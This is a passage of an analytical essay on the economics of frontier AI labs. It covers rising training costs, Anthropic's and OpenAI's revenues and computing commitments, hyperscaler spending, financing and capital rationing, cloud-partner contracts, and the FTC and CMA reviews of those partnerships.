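The cost of the largest runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 by the chips-and-electricity method, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Other estimates from Epoch AI are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives the equivalent of 2.8 times a year for the largest models, and *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives 3.5. These estimates may cover different years and models, so they don't prove that growth has sped up. The 3.5 figure is consistent with Epoch AI's other measurements. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown five times a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, which implies that costs grow about 3.4 times a year (5 divided by 1.49). Over five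 years, costs rise 80-fold at 2.4 times a year and 525-fold at 3.5.

A lab spends more on research than the final training run costs, because researchers also run experiments, train smaller models and abandon some attempts. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, by adding the company's projected loss of $5.2 billion to its revenue. Computing accounted for $6.8 billion of that, mostly for research and training. Epoch AI could not split the remaining $2.9 billion between staff and other costs.

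Chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Cottier and colleagues. Computing now costs far more than staff. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $1.7 billion on staff, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. About $1.1 billion of the staff cost was paid in shares, leaving only around $0.6 billion in cash. By comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Josh You estimated that OpenAI's computing spending is tripling each year, from a higher base. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

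A typical one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much electricity as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has put the cost as high as $50 billion. A lab that rents the site pays for it gradually, and Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Spreading Epoch AI's $38 billion over four years and adding operating costs gives about $10.4 billion a year before the owner's interest and profit, which fits Amodei's range fairly well.

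### Why leading gets dearer while following gets cheaper

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has been falling because chips improve and researchers find training methods that need less computing for the same result. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, Trevor Chow, who writes as tmychow, estimated that better methods supplied half of the hundredfold gain in "effective" computing between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, two years apart. Chow used a logarithmic scale, so half of the gain is a factor of ten, or about 3.2 a year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of 49% yearly improvement in chips, this means the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of about 4.7 each year.

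Suppose that today's best model cost $1 billion to train. If both trends continue, the figures are:

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Cost of a new frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $210 million | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $45 million | $12 billion |
| 3 | $10 million | $43 billion |

A follower uses improvements in methods to reach a known result for less money, while a leader combines the same improvements with a bigger budget to build a model better than any that exists. The table leaves out experiments, data and staff, and the rate at which methods improve is estimated from a single pair of models, so a real follower would probably pay more. But the pattern resembles Gil's 2023 guess that a model one generation old might cost a tenth as much to reproduce.

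The rising cost therefore keeps newcomers away from the frontier, but they can still enter the AI market. A company willing to stay a year or two behind can sell good models cheaply, which limits what the leaders can charge customers who don't need the best model.

### What the labs earn and lose

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it could sell shares to the public. These accounts are the clearest evidence so far of whether a frontier lab can cover its own costs.

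| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Staff costs | $1.86 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Operating margin without share-based pay and donation charges | 19% | 15% |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 were about one and a half times its revenue. In both of these quarters, revenue covered all of its computing costs, for research as well as for customers. Anthropic therefore met the condition set for Amodei's simplified lab about two years before it had told investors to expect a profit.

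Rijo (2026) showed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the third-quarter loss had two main causes. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and it recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price competition had a smaller effect, with price cuts and discounts taking about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

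Of Anthropic's reported $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion reflected the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. That part involved no cash, so headlines about the loss can mislead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same period and that the company spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic therefore reached the frontier, and then a large profit margin by its own adjusted measure, after using only about $10 billion of investors' money, while other companies paid to build most of the data centres.

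OpenAI, by contrast, had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to accounts that the reporter Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, as capefearadvisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of just over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). That was still less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing alone that year.

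Anthropic can therefore cover its costs at the frontier, while its closest rival depends on continued investment. But Anthropic has covered its costs for only a few quarters, and its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

### How much more the hyperscalers can spend

S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft planned $495 billion of capital spending for 2026, 61% more than in 2025. Much of it was for data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for all hyperscalers at nearly $700 billion.

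These budgets overlap with the labs' budgets. When Microsoft builds a data centre and OpenAI rents it, the same chips appear first in Microsoft's capital spending and later in OpenAI's computing bill. Adding the two together would overstate the money available.

Hyperscalers paid for earlier expansion mainly from their profits, but their spending is outgrowing the cash they generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares as a group. Meta had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. The five companies' finances may differ widely, and companies this profitable can borrow a great deal. But a hyperscaler with no free cash flow, meaning no operating cash left after capital spending,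 has to weigh each new investment in an outside lab against its own construction plans.

Chip production also puts a physical limit on the labs' growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending. The two labs have outgrown the market because other users still have most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could expand only about as fast as chip production. AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would require dramatic changes to the economy. A chip shortage would slow every lab at once, which makes it more plausible that training costs will level off, as Amodei expects.

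### The danger of being a year out

Even a lab that can raise enough money may order too much computing capacity. Amodei told Patel that misjudging demand by a single year could bankrupt such a lab.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. If that trend continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend might order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. If its revenue then grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would have $250 billion in annual revenue to cover a $1 trillion annual bill. Amodei said no hedge could save such a lab. Anthropic had therefore ordered enough computing for strong growth, but not enough for two more years of tenfold growth.

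In the first half of 2026, buying too little computing proved a costlier mistake than buying too much. Anthropic's revenue reached a reported annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, well ahead of even the tenfold trend, and the company had to buy extra computing at a premium. OpenAI told investors that its larger supply of computing was an advantage, and taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would be hurt by having underestimated demand. Anthropic kept buying more computing and its margin fell, whereas in Amodei's simplified model of a lab, underestimating demand raises profits.

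The opposite danger is growing. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6 times a year, slightly below the fivefold rate that ruins the lab in Amodei's example. Meanwhile, Anthropic has been signing contracts quickly. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that a draft prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments. By early November, the total for purchases and leases was $895.4 billion, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same commitments.

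Rijo says these payments stretch over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic was already spending in the third quarter. But chip leases typically run for far less than twenty years, so the payments will probably be heaviest in the early years. Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of the $630 billion of contracts described in its first public prospectus. Anthropic has not made the trillion-dollar bet that Amodei warned about, but it would be in trouble if revenue stopped growing for several years.

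### Have investors refused to pay?

Capital rationing is a limit on how much investors or lenders will supply to a firm, even if it offers to pay more. It can happen because a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Suppose a lender wants to get back $108 on average from a $100 loan to a lab. If it thinks the lab has a 50% chance of surviving and expects nothing if the lab fails, it would have to charge 116% interest. But owing that much would make the lab less likely to survive, and if the risk is high enough, no interest rate would give the lender the average return it wants.

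The forecast depends partly on whether lenders and investors ration capital. If labs can always raise more money by paying more for it, high costs reduce profits but need not force anyone out. Under rationing, even a lab with good prospects may have to leave the frontier.

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. About $15 billion paid for buildings and $34.5 billion for chips designed by Google and Broadcom. A separate company borrows the money for the chips, buys them and leases them to Anthropic, whose lease payments repay the lenders.

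Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic defaulted. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference in rates, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

So some investors would take a risk on Anthropic if it paid them enough, which counts against strict rationing, but they supplied only 13% of the chip money. Nobody knows whether Anthropic could have raised all $34.5 billion at 8.5%, or even 10%, without Broadcom's guarantee. If it could have, the guarantee saved it at most about $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion, which is small compared with a computing bill of nearly $40 billion. If it could not have, lenders were rationing Anthropic and the guarantee lifted the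 limit. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint on frontier computing, as long as established suppliers would share the risk.

In October 2026, Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on another chip lease for Anthropic, worth $63 billion. Rationing is a less likely explanation for this second guarantee, because Anthropic had well over $100 billion on hand by then. It probably used Broadcom's credit because that was cheaper than using its own.

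The Information reached a different conclusion, that capital rather than computing had become the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. It made this claim while introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent them out. These companies may well find money scarce, which could raise rents for the labs and slow construction even if investors are eager to fund the labs themselves.

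Labs with little revenue have had a harder time. Sequoia said that Inflection, Adept and Character had dropped out of the race by the end of 2024. Inflection gave up when Microsoft hired most of its staff, though it had raised $1.3 billion only the year before. When Adept's leaders left for Amazon, the company said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting a lot of attention to fundraising. Character turned towards other companies' models after Google hired its founders. Money was clearly part of Adept's problem, but companies seldom announce that investors turned them down. We also can't tell from these cases whether the labs faced rationing or a sensible judgement that they would never earn the money back.

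New labs have still raised billions. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025. Neither had a product on sale when it began raising money. Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models, also raised $2 billion that year. So investors will risk a few billion dollars on a respected team. But $2 billion pays for about 19 days of computing at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. It is harder for a newcomer to raise the tens of billions it would need next, before it has the revenue to reassure lenders.

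### Chow's calculation

Chow thought even well-financed labs would fail as costs rose. His essay, apparently from spring 2025, criticised venture capital firms for backing five or more frontier labs at once, and estimated what a leading lab would have to spend by 2028.

He started with GPT-4's training cost of $63 million. GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much physical compute as GPT-4, and he estimated that labs would need about 30 times as much as GPT-4.5 to keep improving at the same pace until 2028. At roughly 300 times the compute of GPT-4, one training run would cost about $19 billion.

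Chow then estimated the cost of the data centre from the cost of a training run. GPT-4's training took three months and a data centre lasts about four years, long enough for 16 such runs. If the data centre costs as much as all 16 runs together, a $19 billion run implies $304 billion of construction. Chow checked this method against the price of chips. It puts the cost of GPT-4's data centre at about $1 billion, four times the price of its 25,000 chips, but xAI's data centre in Atlanta had cost only about twice as much as its chips. He therefore halved the estimate to get a lower figure of $152 billion.

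Chow's $19 billion estimate has held up well, partly because two errors offset each other. Chow assumed that computing would grow about 3.1 times a year between 2023 and 2028, but Epoch AI's current figure is five times. He also assumed that the price of computing would hardly fall, while Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Chow's method gives about $27 billion with both of Epoch AI's rates. Applying Epoch AI's growth rates for training costs directly gives a range from $5 billion, if costs grow 2.4 times a year, to $33 billion, if they grow 3.5 times.

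The data-centre estimate looks too high. GPT-4's $63 million is about $1.17 per chip-hour, which resembles a rental price. Rent covers electricity and the owner's profit as well as construction, so 16 times the cost of the run is closer to what a tenant would pay over four years than to the cost of building the data centre. Chow's upper figure includes $76 billion of chips. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of the cost of a data centre, and Epoch AI puts servers at 60% of the lifetime cost. Those shares imply a total of roughly $95 billion to $127 billion, or a little more, since equipment and servers include parts other than the main chips.

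Chow also compared his estimates with what technology companies could afford. Microsoft would need all its cash and a year of free cash flow to cover the lower estimate, and all its cash and four years of free cash flow, or all its borrowing capacity, to cover the higher one. That comparison was out of date within about a year. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend an average of $165 billion each in 2026 alone, more than Chow's lower estimate. This spending is consuming the hyperscalers' free cash flow, as he expected, but they have gone ahead with it.

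The comparison leaves out the revenue a data centre earns. After a three-month training run, a lab can use the chips to serve customers for almost four more years. When Chow wrote, Anthropic's annual revenue was still in the low billions, and he identified big technology companies as the main funders of frontier labs. A lab that takes in $17 billion a quarter can pay for much of its computing itself.

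Chow argued that if scaling up computing keeps producing better models, and better models keep producing much larger economic returns, every lab has a reason to spend more. Supporting several labs would then require all the big technology companies to stake their entire businesses on them. Chow thought they would be unwilling to, so only a few labs would survive and investors would lose their money in most of the rest. He expected a comfortable oligopoly only if scaling became less effective, because labs could then settle into separate specialities.

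This reverses a common version of the forecast, in which the cost of continued scaling produces the oligopoly by keeping newcomers out. Chow argued that the same costs also push out incumbents. To show that labs could not survive by specialising, he cited usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A typical model stayed among the five most used for only three weeks, which suggested that customers leave as soon as something better appears. The data is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lab's new model often displaces its own previous one, so the top models can change often while the top labs stay the same.

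The calculation also doesn't establish how many labs will survive. Five data centres at Chow's original prices would cost between $760 billion and $1.5 trillion. AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so the industry could pay for all five within two years if it spent the money on nothing else. It has many other uses for the money, so five may be too many, but three is still possible on these figures. The same five labs have stayed in contention since 2024, but Chow's test date is 2028, and the cost of competing could rise tenfold by then.

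### Whether a lab still needs a sponsor

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17 and sold about $81 billion of shares that week. At the end of September it already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The combined $228 billion would cover its computing bill for more than five years at the third-quarter rate. If the bill kept quadrupling every year and Anthropic earned nothing, the money would last about 19 months.

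A lab in this position can raise cash from the public markets instead of from a hyperscaler. Google and Meta have been public companies for years, and SpaceXAI's parent sold shares to the public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Of Epoch AI's five labs, only OpenAI still relies on private investors.

Anthropic still depends on cloud companies in other ways. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are also its competitors. It has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and Google guarantees part of the rent on the data centres in Epoch AI's case study. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plans to set up its own data centres, which may reduce some of this dependence. But owning equipment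 takes far more capital than renting it, and Anthropic has so far kept its capital spending very low.

Anthropic could raise money in the markets only once it had billions in revenue, and it reached that point with help from cloud companies that invested in it and built its computing capacity. A new lab with $2 billion from venture investors has no comparable way to pay for the years before it earns that much, so it would probably still need a sponsor, perhaps a chip supplier such as Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of every chip it helps to finance.

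Public investors can also change their minds much faster than a company can cancel a data centre. If AI shares fell sharply, Anthropic could put its cash and revenue toward its fixed commitments, while OpenAI would have to keep raising money to cover its losses. Hyperscalers would also be under pressure because their free cash flow is close to zero, but they could cut construction and rely on their older businesses again. A struggling lab might then have to turn to one of them after all.

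## What the labs' contracts with cloud companies show

In the "proxy war" Gil imagined, each lab had one cloud company as its investor and supplier. OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft followed that pattern closely. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each buy computing from several large suppliers, and Microsoft has invested in both labs.

### OpenAI's suppliers

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. By October 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. Microsoft also gained the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and each company shared some of its revenue with the other.

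OpenAI soon wanted more computing than Microsoft was providing. In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. OpenAI then agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle as part of its Stargate data-centre programme. When it restructured in October 2025, it also promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Both figures come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts contracts at face value. No public OpenAI filing sets out its cancellation rights, so it could have to pay much less.

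Amazon then planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI in April. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, though they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can also license them to others. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the change, puts that share at 20%. If the share applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, it was worth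 about $8 billion a year at the August 2026 revenue rate.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft used to depend on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. They now continue to 2030 regardless. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for more predictable income and a very large customer.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic had two cloud investors almost from the start. By the end of 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. The *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia joined them in November 2025. Microsoft offered up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure.

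The deals grew quickly in 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion in April. By October, Amazon had invested $18 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It therefore seems to have paid one more instalment of $5 billion by then.

Anthropic's spending commitments are now much larger than these investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion with Google until 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon until 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft until 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031. Its current contract with Amazon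 averages about $11 billion a year, up from $0.8 billion a year under the 2023 contract.

Unexpected demand drove much of this expansion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic scrambled for capacity after customers adopted Claude Code and Cowork, another Claude product, much faster than the company had expected.

One of Anthropic's new suppliers, SpaceX, is also a direct competitor. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus a contract to rent computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to capefearadvisors. By October, Anthropic expected the monthly bill to reach $3.1 billion once SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, had delivered everything. The contracts could bring SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according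 to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic therefore gets a large supply of Nvidia chips without a long commitment, but SpaceXAI could withdraw them if its plans change.

### Google, SpaceXAI and Meta

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, so its frontier lab has no outside sponsor. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs and decides internally how much computing power the lab gets. The arrangement is secure for DeepMind, but Google also rents TPUs to Anthropic, and DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents out.

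SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, has become unusually dependent on Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI. Anthropic's contracts are worth about 63% of SpaceX's revenue on a yearly basis, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Anthropic cancelled them, SpaceXAI would have more chips for its own models but much less money to run them.

Meta, which funds its lab with revenue from its social networks, comes closest to being an ordinary large customer. AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion in Meta's contracts to buy outside computing, less than a tenth of the figure for OpenAI.

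| Lab | Investment from cloud companies | Computing arrangements | Chips | Exclusivity and main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, $13.75 billion by October 2024; Amazon, $50 billion planned | About $730 billion of contracts, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft | Nvidia, with Trainium planned | Microsoft lost its exclusivity, and its revenue share now has a cap |
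| Anthropic | Amazon, $18 billion; Google, $10 billion in 2026 after earlier investments; Microsoft, up to $5 billion | About $901 billion of purchases and leases, mostly computing | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia | Two main clouds at first, many suppliers now |
| Google DeepMind | Google owns the lab | Google allocates capacity internally | TPUs | Google now also finances and supplies Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX owns the lab | The group owns data centres and rents out capacity | Nvidia | A rival lab has become a major tenant |
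| Meta | None | Its own data centres, plus $65.2 billion of outside contracts | Nvidia, among others | No sponsor and no exclusive cloud |

The industry no longer pairs each lab with a single cloud company. OpenAI fitted that pattern until Microsoft's exclusivity weakened, and DeepMind still does only because the lab and its cloud belong to the same company. OpenAI's contracts remain fairly concentrated, with Oracle and Microsoft accounting for about three-quarters of their value. The minimums in Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up only about 31% of its commitments.

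Buying from several clouds makes a lab less vulnerable to any one of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the contracts on AIStockWire's list, so their suppliers increasingly depend on the same two customers.

### How an investment comes back as revenue

The FTC's staff called one feature of the early partnerships "circular spending". The cloud company invested in the lab, and the lab had to spend much of the money on that company's computing. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works:

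1. A cloud company pays $5 billion for shares in a lab, which promises to spend the same amount on its cloud.
2. Over the next two years, the lab uses the money to rent chips.
3. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue. If the chips, buildings and electricity cost it $3 billion, it also reports a gross profit of $2 billion.
4. The $5 billion has returned to the cloud company, which has in effect paid for the shares with $3 billion worth of computing.

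The investor gets the shares at a discount only if the chips would otherwise have sat idle. If another customer would have paid $5 billion to use them, the investor gives up $5 billion of sales. The FTC found that computing was scarce in 2023 and 2024, so the sponsors probably gave up more than the example suggests.

Revenue from a sponsored lab is also weak evidence of demand for AI, because the supplier's own money pays for the computing the lab uses. Investors who see only the cloud company's sales growth could mistake that revenue for spending by the lab's customers.

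In the early deals, the whole investment could come back as cloud spending. Amazon's first $4 billion matched the amount Anthropic agreed to spend with it over five years, and Google's $2.55 billion was less than the $3 billion Anthropic committed to spend with Google. Amazon's $18 billion investment now covers only about 16% of Anthropic's minimum spending with it, and Anthropic earned nearly that much from its customers in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI is more circular, because it would cover about 36% of OpenAI's contracts with Amazon and OpenAI was still losing money. That percentage assumes those contracts are worth about $138 billion, which is what remains after subtracting Anthropic's minimum from the $248 billion of contracts AIStockWire counts between Amazon and the two labs.

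Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, described an agreement that lets Anthropic give the chip supplier Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. Interest normally runs at 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, so no cash changes hands until the notes are due. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.19 billion two years later.

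Amazon can also recover money through its business with Anthropic. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that would normally have become shares. Amazon regularly owes Anthropic money because some of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon's cloud. When the loans mature, Amazon can choose to deduct what Anthropic owes from those payments. This has become a more practical way to collect a debt as cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue has grown, from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

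### What each side risks

A lab's main risk is that it must pay fixed bills from sales that can fall. Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's bill for the 12 months from October at $70.7 billion.

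About $451.6 billion, half of the total, falls before the end of 2030. That is about $106 billion a year, more than twice the average over the full term. Anthropic needs to grow rapidly to afford this, although its cash gives it time to adjust. It is also offering lower prices to customers who sign long contracts with minimum spending, which would pass part of the risk to them.

Late delivery is a problem for both sides. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver, but cancelling doesn't give it the chips it needed. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. The cloud company also has to build or rent a data centre before the customer pays for using it.

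A minimum-payment contract also can't protect a supplier if the customer runs out of money. AIStockWire counts $248 billion for the two labs, which equals about two-fifths of the $578 billion in future sales that Amazon's cloud business had under contract at the end of September. Amazon could probably absorb a default and find other uses for the chips, but a default could ruin smaller suppliers. Anthropic's yearly commitment to the data-centre company Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' figures.

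### What the regulators found

The FTC's staff obtained internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Their January 2025 study withheld many names to protect confidential information, so readers often can't tell which company wrote a document.

The documents suggested that several cloud companies linked investment decisions to cloud contracts, although one cloud company had said publicly that it kept them separate. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another expected to recover the cost of the data centres it built for its lab and, if the lab defaulted, to resell the capacity or use it itself. At least one contract barred a lab from releasing a new model on its own before offering it on the sponsor's cloud.

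The staff were concerned that sponsors might limit rivals' access to computing and skilled researchers, that contracts and technical differences might make it hard for labs to switch clouds, and that sponsors might gain sensitive information that others lacked. They had some evidence for the concern about computing. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Large commitments to a few labs can therefore leave less computing for newcomers and keep the number of competitors small, though a general chip shortage would have hurt startups even without the partnerships.

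The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the staff stressed that it was not a full analysis of competition. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported its release but disagreed with part of it in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (Ferguson, 2025). Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered a narrower question, whether Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger. British merger law applies when a company gains control of another or moves to a higher level of control. The levels, from lowest to highest, are "material influence", control in practice and legal control, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not moved to a higher level.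 It therefore decided in March 2025, 15 months after first asking for comments, that it could not investigate the partnership as a merger, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dropped its probe into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, having already closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the Microsoft decision was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

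The companies have since removed some of the restrictions themselves, most clearly when Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. But after the FTC's study and the CMA's decision, they also added ties that neither regulator had considered. Microsoft invested in Anthropic, and Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI.

### Keeping a weak lab alive

Sponsors can keep a lab going while it loses money. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. Without outside money, it might not have survived long enough to find its customers, so sponsorship probably helped keep the number of frontier labs from falling.

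Anthropic was growing very fast, however, and the contracts offer less help to a lab in decline. Google can delay part of its further $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so the money could become harder to get when Anthropic needed it most. Amazon will release its remaining $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which helps a lab expand but does not oblige Amazon to rescue one that is losing customers.

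Sponsors still have strong reasons to help a lab in financial trouble. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and loans at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. If Anthropic could not pay its bills, Amazon would probably lose more by forcing it into bankruptcy than by accepting delayed payment.

Microsoft has a weaker reason to save OpenAI as a company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to carry on alone. When Inflection, Adept and Character struggled in 2024, cloud companies got what they wanted by hiring the labs' leaders and licensing their technology, without keeping the labs competitive.

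### Sponsors as competitors

A cloud company may eventually prefer its own models. In a document that the FTC obtained, one company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At least one company planned to train its models on its partner's output. But another company's executives thought it made little sense to pay for their own models as well as their partner's.

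Google already has a frontier lab, and Microsoft and Amazon have put former startup leaders in charge of their own AI teams. If one of these companies built a model as good as its partner's, it could stop financing the partner, and the number of frontier labs might stay the same even as the labs themselves changed. Anthropic would survive such a break more easily than OpenAI would have in 2023, because it can already run its models on chips from several suppliers. Anthropic would still have to find computing capacity quickly and might lose access to some customers, since its cloud partners also help sell its models.

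### Owners in common

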